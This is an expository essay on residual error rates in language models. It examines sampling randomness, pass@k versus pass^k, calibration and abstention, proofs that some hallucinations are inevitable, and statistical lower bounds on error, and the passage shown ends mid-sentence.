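# Residual error rates in language models and the limits of reliable deployment

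## The argument and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question or an instruction, it writes an answer. People now use language models to draft letters, write software, answer customers and operate computers, and on many of these tasks the models are usually right. A model's residual error rate is the share of its outputs, on a stated set of tasks, that still fail a stated standard after developers and users have applied the available improvements. Many researchers argue that this rate can fall a long way but never reach zero, though they disagree about what that implies for how the models should be used.

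A model that is right 99 times in 100 is good enough for drafting emails, because the sender reads each draft and fixes the occasional bad one. A hospital that let the same model set 200 drug doses a day, with nobody checking, should expect two wrong doses daily. With a later model that is right 9,999 times in 10,000, the hospital can expect one wrong dose every fifty days. It may decide that this rate is acceptable, in which case the better model is good enough for both uses and has removed the difference between them. Or the hospital may go on to let the model choose the drug as well, a harder job on which it is again wrong one time in 100, and the difference then moves from setting doses to choosing drugs.

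### The four premises

The case for expecting the difference to move, and for doing something about it, runs as follows.

1. Every language model keeps some error rate above zero. A critic may reply that this depends on the task and on what counts as an error, since a fully specified sum has one right answer and nothing in the sum stops a model from giving it every time.
2. Some uses cannot tolerate that rate. A critic may deny that any use demands perfection, because the people who do the work now make mistakes too.
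3. As models improve, people give them harder tasks, so errors persist in practice. A critic may say that nothing forces this: a model that does one job well can go on doing it, and a firm can quietly withdraw it from a job it does badly.
4. People must therefore draw the line between reliable and unreliable uses deliberately, by technical means, by social norms, or by both. A critic may hold that ordinary trial and error will draw the line well enough without a plan.

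Premises 1 and 2 alone yield a list of unsuitable uses, which could shrink each year until it no longer mattered. Premise 3 would keep the list long. No theorem about models can settle Premise 3, because it is a claim about managers and customers at least as much as about models.

Two sources give figures for the human comparison in premise 2. *Ordinary Incompetence*, a page on gwern.net, cites a reliability handbook in which human error rates seldom fall much below 1 in 10,000 for even the simplest industrial tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave elementary questions to people working with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They dropped every question that more than a quarter of people missed, and still only 90.8% of the answers to the remaining questions were correct. Perfection is clearly the wrong standard, but the comparison does not always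 favour the model, since one that is right 99 times in 100 errs a hundred times as often as a person who errs once in 10,000.

Whether anyone checks the output before it takes effect also matters. Agents are models that act through tools such as a browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when it works alone. Premise 2 therefore depends on the break-even error rate, the rate at which the gains from using a model equal the losses from its mistakes.

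### Why the same prompt can succeed once and fail once

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a single unlucky draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

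Suppose a model is about to write a dose, and it gives the correct token, "40", a probability of 0.99 and the token "400" a probability of 0.01. The same prompt will then produce the wrong dose in one run in a hundred, on average.

The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Pass@k* that a higher temperature flattens the probabilities, and that at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. A temperature T replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 0.5 the odds against "400" rise from 99 to 1 to 9,801 to 1, and at T = 0 the model never prints the wrong dose. This works only because the most likely token was the right one. If the model had put 0.6 on "400" and 0.4 on "40", temperature 0 would print the wrong dose every time, while ordinary sampling would print the right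 one in about four runs out of ten.

Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers in practice. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is the load on the server. Computers round off long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can change with how many users' requests the server processes together. When two tokens are nearly tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of models, reports that the lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. After the lab made the arithmetic independent of load, all 1,000 were identical.

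Outputs can differ in wording without differing in correctness, though. In the experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the same code at temperature 0. The versions differed in variable names, layout and comments, but all were correct.

Agents' runs can diverge in more ways because agents take many steps in environments that may themselves change. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. They trace the gap to random sampling, noise in the environment, ambiguous instructions, and plans that vary from run to run. When they removed the randomness from sampling in three smaller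 open models, two became steadier and one became worse, but all three still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another.

### What an error rate is a rate of

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides all plausible outputs into a set V of valid outputs and a set E of errors, and defines the error rate as the probability that an output drawn from the model is in E. For a collection of tasks, the error rate is the average of this probability over the tasks.

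The definition leaves open what goes into E. That depends on the acceptance standard, the test that settles whether an output counts as right for a given use. Changing the standard can enormously change the same model's error rate. Jiang and colleagues had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, attempt five repairs to real software. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but only one of the five fully resolved its task. The error rate is therefore 20% if we count failed tests and 80% if we count unresolved tasks. Five tasks are far too few to rate Claude Code, but they show how large the effect of the standard can be.

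Sometimes the standard is faulty. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues scored agents on only the 26 sound tasks, every agent's accuracy rose. In other cases, nobody has told the agent what the standard is. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their task instructions to spell out what the scoring script would check, the GPT-5 agent's success rate on a single run rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, eliminating about a quarter of its failures without any change to the model.

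An error rate therefore depends on the model, the set of tasks and the acceptance standard, so the claim "this model is 99% accurate" is incomplete without the tasks and the standard. Reliability engineers have long defined reliability in a similar way, as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, this definition presupposes an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands and bounded operating conditions, and all three are still unsettled for AI agents.

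Residual error also differs from irreducible error, which is error that no model could remove under the stated conditions, however large or well trained. Ask for a child's dose of a drug that doctors prescribe by body weight, leave out the weight, and the best possible model can only guess. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats this as a property of the task. He defines a reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves, and splits the shortfall into two parts:

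1 − (reliability ceiling) = (resolvable gap) + (subjective gap)

More context closes the resolvable gap. For example, a model that is given the child's weight no longer has to guess it. The subjective gap arises where the right answer depends on taste, as with a poem, and nothing can close it. Formal proofs, arithmetic and completely specified code have neither gap, so according to Majumdar these tasks impose no floor on the error rate.

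This helps the critic of premise 1 by refuting the claim that every task contains irreducible error. But it does not show that any actual model reaches zero error on the tasks without irreducible error, because a model can do worse than its input allows. (Majumdar's ceiling also measures information, so a ceiling of 0.9 does not translate directly into one wrong answer in ten.) Premise 1 is easiest to defend as a claim about residual error over the broad mix of tasks that people bring to a model.

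### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement given as an answer. A misspelt greeting or a program that crashes is also an error, but neither asserts a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, and all were wrong.

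The instruction invited an abstention, meaning a refusal to answer, such as "I don't know". When a model can abstain, its error rate depends on which outputs count as errors. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 5 wrongly and abstains on 15, then 5 per cent of its outputs are false, or 5.9 per cent of the answers it attempted. If the use requires an answer every time, 20 per cent of its outputs fail. A pharmacist who takes over whenever the model abstains cares mostly about the false answers, but in an unattended system all 20 may have to count as failures.

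As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, provided that abstaining is not itself an error. This is an extreme counterexample to premise 1. Nobody would use such a model, so the premise must also require the model to answer a useful share of what people ask.

Whether a model can abstain in the right places depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Testers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct, and averaging the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

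Good calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong. A model that is right 99 times in 100 and attaches 99% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no help in finding the wrong one. For that, its confidence has to be lower on the answers it gets wrong, a property that Rabanser and colleagues measure separately as discrimination. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a widely deployed model that lacks this property and runs on users' own devices. The model confidently made things up when it should have been cautious, and refused when caution was unnecessary. No signal that took little compute could separate its confident errors from its confident correct answers using a single answer, but repeating the question and comparing the answers did.

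### One success and unbroken success

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.99 and k = 10, pass@10 differs from 1 by only 10^−20, so at least one success is almost certain. Pass^10, the probability that all ten attempts succeed, is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so about 10% of ten-attempt batches contain a failure.

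Which of the two matters depends on whether someone can pick out the good attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can generate ten candidates and keep one that passes. But an airline cannot hold ten conversations with a customer and keep the best, which is why Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service. Kelly and colleagues call what a model can do at least once its capability ceiling, and what it does every time its reliability floor. In their tests, even leading models of late 2026 sometimes failed elementary questions that they answered correctly on other attempts.

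The formulas apply to one task at a time, and an average over tasks can mislead. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. The first always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and never on the others, so its average pass^10 is 0.90. The second has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^10 is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. An operator can learn which tasks the first model fails and avoid giving it those, but can't do the same for the second because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

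*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that putting a success rate measured from a few runs directly into the formula for pass@k underestimates it on average. The same shortcut overestimates pass^k. The standard remedy is to make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n include a success (for pass@k) or are all successes (for pass^k). With five successes in six attempts, this gives a pass^4 of 5/15, or 0.33, while the shortcut gives 0.48.

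Each attempt must also be a fresh try at the problem. Jiang and colleagues criticise evaluations that instead count each test of a single program as an attempt in the formula. By that method, a faulty program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976.

### Four aspects of reliability

Two systems with the same error rate can still differ in ways that decide whether anyone should rely on them. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other fields where failures kill people, and took from it four aspects of reliability:

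- Consistency: the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: performance holds up, or declines gradually, when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- Predictability: the system's confidence matches its results, so that users can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Bounded severity, which they label safety: when the system does fail, the harm stays within acceptable limits.

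An error rate doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by occasionally misnaming a folder, and the other by permanently deleting shared documents.

They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, which would make the separate measurements pointless. They grant this for a model with perfect accuracy, which would be consistent by definition and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But a model with less than perfect accuracy isn't necessarily reliable, and their own tests of 15 models found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They expect accuracy to remain imperfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

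## Proofs that some errors must occur

Some papers defend premise 1 by arguing that mathematics rules out a model without errors. This is a stronger defence than predicting that accuracy will stay imperfect because researchers will keep making benchmarks harder. The best-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), relies on diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

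### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues consider only a model's inputs and outputs. They define a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes, which turns any string of text into another. They also represent the truth as a function, f, which gives each prompt its one correct answer. A model hallucinates if its output differs from f's on at least one prompt. This is a broad use of the word, since any wrong output counts.

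The proof begins with a list of models. Every existing model's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length, and a computer can list all the programs with this property. Each stage of a model's training has its own place on the list, so the proof still applies however long a model trains. A second list contains the prompts, and the two lists form a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt.

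The next step is to build f from the table's diagonal. For prompt 1, look up the answer of model 1 and let f be something else. For prompt 2, do the same with model 2, and so on. Here is the construction for three models and three prompts, where "something else" means the diagonal answer plus 1:

| | 2 + 2 = ? | 3 + 3 = ? | 4 + 4 = ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 6 | 8 |
| Model B | 4 | **6** | 9 |
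| Model C | 5 | 6 | **8** |
| f | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Model A is wrong on the first prompt when measured against f, Model B on the second, and Model C on the third. A fourth model would be wrong on the fourth prompt, and so on. Since the list contains every model of the stated kind, every such model is wrong on at least one prompt.

Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction so that each model is wrong on infinitely many prompts instead of just one. They choose f so that its answer to prompt k differs from those of all the first k models. If f is one more than the largest of those answers, the bottom row becomes 5, 7, 10. Model A is now wrong on every prompt, Model B on every prompt from the second onwards, and Model C from the third. The paper also shows that any single computable model, however long it runs, gives wrong answers for some f. A model therefore cannot eliminate its errors by checking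 its own work, because a model with a self-check is still a computable function.

The table also shows the argument's weak point. Under f, 2 + 2 is 5, so Model A's answer of 4 counts as an error and Model C's mistake counts as correct. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so errors that are inevitable in the formal world are also inevitable in the real one. But they have proved only that some truth function defeats the models, not that the answers to the questions people actually ask form such a function.

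Bowen Xu (2025) raises this objection, among others, in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. The paper points out that an adversarial world can make any model wrong, and that many questions have more than one acceptable answer. Real prompts also have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a complete table of answers would in theory avoid every error. That last objection is correct, but nobody will ever build such a table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

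### Questions that no program can settle

A better version of the argument uses questions whose correct answers don't depend on the model's answers, such as whether a given computer program eventually stops. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computable procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that uses it to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. A model that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore get some of them wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) notes that this holds for any computable system, whether neural, symbolic, statistical or rule-based.

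A model that always abstains makes no errors, so Imamura examines how much a system can answer if it is never wrong. A consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. No computable system that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the undecided ones. A computable system that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes.

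The obstacle disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a procedure exists that answers every question correctly. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list this domain as prone to hallucination, because the worst-case running time of any such procedure grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. The two papers are consistent, since a correct program exists but would run for longer than anyone could wait on some quite short statements.

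### Limits on computation per token

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from running time that a language model cannot have carried out a task that needs more steps than the model performs, so a correct answer to such a task is an accident. A standard model performs roughly N² × d arithmetic operations to process N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, whatever the tokens mean. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, for any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or an equation to solve.

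"Hallucination Stations" (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) bases its argument on the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can be solved with a larger time allowance but not with a smaller one. The paper concludes that language models must hallucinate on tasks whose running time grows with the cube of the input size or faster. The same limit applies to checking answers. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with all the others, a checker must examine about 10^17 routes, so a second model cannot verify the first one's answer.

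I the argument's own terms, though, some of the examples fail.

The time-hierarchy theorem guarantees that hard problems exist but does not identify them. Sikka and Sikka offer matrix multiplication as an example, which takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. But a prompt that writes out two n-by-n matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so if N is the prompt's length, N² is at least 4n⁴, which exceeds n³. Their figure of 10^17 routes arises only because they forbid the checker to use bounds or shortcuts, and conventional software would do just as badly under that rule.

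A more basic reply is that a model can write many tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and each one adds another round of computation. Almost all current language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of intermediate steps can grow as a power of the input length, idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, including every cubic-time task. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T steps are enough for any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve.

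Some of the earlier proofs that chains of thought add power relied on unproven conjectures about complexity. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) removed the need for those conjectures, and in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the added power as established. All these results concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find.

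Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape this limit, because each step still uses the same limited amount of computation and because token budgets are too small for many tasks. The first reason is weak, since many small steps can add up to a long calculation. The second is sound for tasks that need exponential time, but ordinary software fails at those tasks too. Sikka and Sikka also concede that models combined with other systems can do more. A model that writes a route-planning program and runs it can use far more computation than its own network performs.

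### Conditions that training did not cover

Bowen Xu argues that some errors are inevitable when a model learns from experience in an open world, where new tasks keep arriving and past regularities may fail. In a closed world, the situations a model meets in use resemble those in its training data. Xu holds that developers can correct errors that contradict the training data, because the data are finite, but that false generalisations to new cases are inevitable in an open world. An example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects breakfast every morning until the farmer kills it. Xu bases the argument on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no way of generalising is better than any other unless one assumes something about the cases to come.

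Abstaining can't solve this problem without making the model less useful. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if that question never appeared in its training data. A second model trained to catch errors can't remove them all either, because it also has to generalise.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a generalisation that might fail will not necessarily fail. A turkey that expects to be fed every morning would be right if its farmer became a vegetarian. Bowen Xu does establish that good results under past conditions cannot guarantee good results under different ones. This matters a great deal for a customer-service model that will have to handle new products and laws, and much less for one that adds up columns of figures.

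### Answering as an auction

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model and treats answering as an auction. Parts of the network, each holding some knowledge, bid to influence the answer. The proof draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for getting useful information out of self-interested participants. An ideal auction would have four properties:

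- Truthfulness: no part gains by misreporting its knowledge.
- Conservation: the credits and charges of all the parts sum to zero, which is meant to stop the answer from containing more than they supplied.
- Participation: no part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that the four cannot all hold when the knowledge is "contested", which roughly means that all the parts share some relevant fact. Truthfulness and optimality together almost completely fix what each part must pay, and the payments can balance only if the total credit splits into pieces that each ignore one part's report. Suppose two parts can each reveal a fact worth 1. If the facts differ, revealing both is worth 2, and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the credit splits. If both parts hold the same fact, revealing it twice is still worth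 only 1, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. That remainder belongs to both parts jointly, so no permitted payment can cover it.

The conflict disappears if the parts hold separate facts, if one answer can express the whole relevant truth, or if honesty has to be advantageous only on average. Karpowicz also says explicitly that the theorem does not show that any output is false, or that every model or query must fail. In a companion result for transformers, dividing the network into parts differently changes the amount of excess confidence but not the output. The theorem is therefore poor support for premise 1, which is about wrong outputs.

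### How often the errors occur

Even when a proof shows that errors exist, it doesn't show how often they occur. A model could err on infinitely many prompts that nobody ever sends. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this objection into a theorem. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth function on which every computable model errs infinitely often. But they then define a model's hallucination probability as the chance that it gives an unacceptable answer to a random prompt, with each prompt weighted by how likely it is to occur.

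An infinite set of errors can have a tiny probability. Suppose prompt number i occurs with probability 1/2^i, and a model is right on the first 20 prompts and wrong on all the others. It errs on infinitely many prompts, but a user sees an error only about once in a million prompts.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is a training procedure that works for every truth function and every distribution of prompts. For any targets ε and δ above zero, enough training data will give

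Pr(hallucination probability < ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability is over the random choice of training data. The data must meet two conditions. The training prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts the model will face in use, and each must come with an acceptable answer. (They remark that it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each prompt to be acceptable.) To know in advance how much data is enough, a developer also needs a limit on how common long prompts are.

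The proof uses a deliberately crude procedure that memorises the training examples and returns an empty answer to everything else. Since very long prompts are rare, a large enough memory covers nearly everything that users send. But the data required grows exponentially with prompt length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no procedure can avoid exponential growth in the worst case unless it exploits regularities in language.

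Their theorem therefore does not predict that real models will approach zero error, but it weakens the case for using the diagonal argument to explain the errors people see. Suzuki and colleagues argue that if a deployed model makes mistakes often enough to matter, the cause is its data or its algorithm, including limits on computation. Bowen Xu accepts the theorem for a closed world but denies that the future will match the training data. That disagreement is about the conditions of a particular deployment, and computability theory cannot settle it. Some theorists have since moved from asking whether errors occur to studying how often they occur, as in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026).

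### What follows for deployment

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control, and they call this a direct corollary of their result. There may be good reasons for such a rule, but the theorem isn't one of them, because the same reasoning would rule out pocket calculators and aircraft autopilots. Each is a computable procedure, and we can construct a truth function that it gets wrong.

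Giving a model a fixed set of software tools also doesn't free it from proofs of this kind. Xu and colleagues exempt a model with a database or a search engine from their theorem because it learns about f from something other than training examples. But the model and its tools together are still a computable procedure, so a new diagonal argument can construct a function that the combination gets wrong. The tools may make the system far more accurate on real questions, which is a good reason to use them.

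A buyer can therefore reject, on mathematical grounds alone, any promise that a model will answer every possible question correctly. But suppose a hospital only wants doses for 500 drugs at each whole-kilogram body weight from 1 to 150, a total of 75,000 questions. These theorems do not rule out a model that answers all of them correctly, though they give the hospital no reason to think its own model does. With a fixed input form and a deterministic system, staff could check every answer in advance. If nurses can instead type questions in their own words, there are far too many possible prompts to check, and the hospital has to rely on an estimate of how often the model will be wrong.

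## Statistical limits on how low the error rate can go

Unlike proofs that only show errors exist, statistical arguments quantify the minimum error rate. Some minimums are based on facts that rarely appear in a model's training data, and others on details missing from the user's prompt. Each minimum holds only under certain conditions, which developers and users can often change.

### Facts that follow from no rule

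Developers first train a model to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a base model that fits its training text well must state falsehoods at a certain minimum rate, even if every document in the collection is true.

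Their result covers arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the novel *The Shining*. Nothing about the book implies that it came out in 1977, so a model can learn the year only from text that mentions it. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of addition can work out a sum it has never seen.

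### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to errors of every kind by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of recognising it. In the recognition task, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier must label each statement as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random.

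Any language model can sit this exam, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is the probability that each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors, all equally often. The model's error rate as a writer then has a minimum that depends on its error rate in the exam:

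error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

Both ways of failing the exam produce the factor of 2. If the classifier accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the exam contains it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the writing error rate rises by at least twice as much as the exam error rate. Suppose instead that the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text, and hence 15% of the exam. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. Valid statements can make up only a little of that 30%, because there are just |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

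Suppose a model must name a person's birthday that appears nowhere in its training data, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the exam wrong. With δ at zero, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

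The inequality is much less useful when there are few ways to be wrong. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1, which leaves no useful bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple choice. They illustrate it with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", while the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time.

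That minimum disappears with a model that reads the whole sentence. DeepSeek-V3 has a similar problem with spelling. In ten separate trials, it answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Errors like these come from a particular model's design, and a better design can remove them, but no design can recover a birthday that no document mentions.

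### Facts that appear only once

The proof estimates how often a model will face such gaps using Alan Turing's method for working out how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains ten mentions of birthdays: five of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two private citizens. If you remove one mention at random, the chance that its subject doesn't appear among the other nine is 2 in 10, because only the two private citizens are mentioned just once. The share of mentions whose subject appears only once, here 20%, therefore estimates the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new.

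A calibrated base model that faces the same mix of people will have no information about roughly 20% of them. Its guesses for those people will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues make this precise. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N the number of training examples, and |E| the number of wrong answers to each question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

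error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training data contain 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. Then s is 0.20, the next two terms subtract 0.0055 and 0.0146, and a calibrated model must get at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. With one million examples and the same s, the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%, because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of how much it leaves out.

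The 18% minimum is also close to the highest that could be proved without further assumptions. A program that memorises every birthday it has seen and guesses the others at random is calibrated, and with 100 million examples it gets at most 20.1% of the questions wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work that appeared in *Nature*, compares the bound with familiar cases. National capitals appear many times in training data, so s is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Authors, libraries and publishers also repeat references to books and articles, so s should be low for these too, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it shows that s can be a poor predictor of the actual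 rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about the same mix of people as the training data cover. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when the mix differs. That seems right for a genealogy service, whose customers mostly ask about obscure ancestors, but a quiz app that asks only about presidents could have an error rate far below 18%.

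### How abstention escapes the bound

In this argument, calibration concerns the probabilities a model gives to whole texts, not the confidence it expresses to a user. Pretraining tends to produce calibration. It penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each training text. If too much or too little of the model's output lay above the threshold, multiplying the probabilities above it by a common factor and rescaling the total to 1 would reduce the penalty. Training therefore pushes δ towards zero.

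A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it still satisfies the inequality. If 90% of birthday questions in the training text are answered with a date and the rest with "I don't know", δ for this model is 0.9, which cancels the other terms. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

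Putting more abstentions into the pretraining text would not have the same effect. A calibrated model copies how often the text abstains, but it need not abstain in the right places. If the text leaves 10% of birthday questions unanswered at random, the model can match it by doing the same, and it will still invent dates for most of the people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. The model has to depart from its training text by abstaining more where it has less information. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Miao and Kearns (2025) tried a related approach in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, shifting probability towards facts that a model had learned well. This made the model less calibrated and reduced its hallucinations.

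Giving up calibration is not enough by itself, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will very probably produce false ones. Suppose at most one in a thousand of the unseen statements can be true. Then, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new statements are false, and this holds however large the training set is. (More data could still help by giving the model less reason to say anything new.)

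This result depends on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model can correctly state that 48,213 + 7,904 = 56,117 without having seen that sum. Das and Srivastava tested the link on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. When a model wrote more new sentences, human and AI judges decided that more of its output did not count as reviews. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the link holds for modern language models, and note that feedback on a model's outputs may weaken it.

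Abstaining also has a price. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models from 2025 a test called SimpleQA, which consists of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini made far fewer false statements but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. It was still wrong on 57% of the questions it attempted, so it often answered when it should have abstained. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing that remains after post-training on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

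In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are avoidable but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable. Both claims can be true because a model that declines such a question avoids giving a false answer but still doesn't give a correct one. For premise 1, the single-occurrence bound is therefore good evidence about base models and systems that must always answer, but weak evidence about a model that may hand the question to a person.

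### Information missing from the prompt

A user who asks about phones may mean landlines. If the model describes mobiles, its answer is wrong for that user, although nobody could tell from the question and answer alone. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. Majumdar's reliability ceiling covers them directly, because it depends on how much of the right output the prompt determines.

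The ceiling uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a hospital prescribes four doses of a drug equally often, then before reading the prompt the uncertainty about the right dose, H(Y), is 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. The prompt X removes some of this uncertainty, and the average amount it removes is the mutual information, I(X;Y). Majumdar defines the ceiling as

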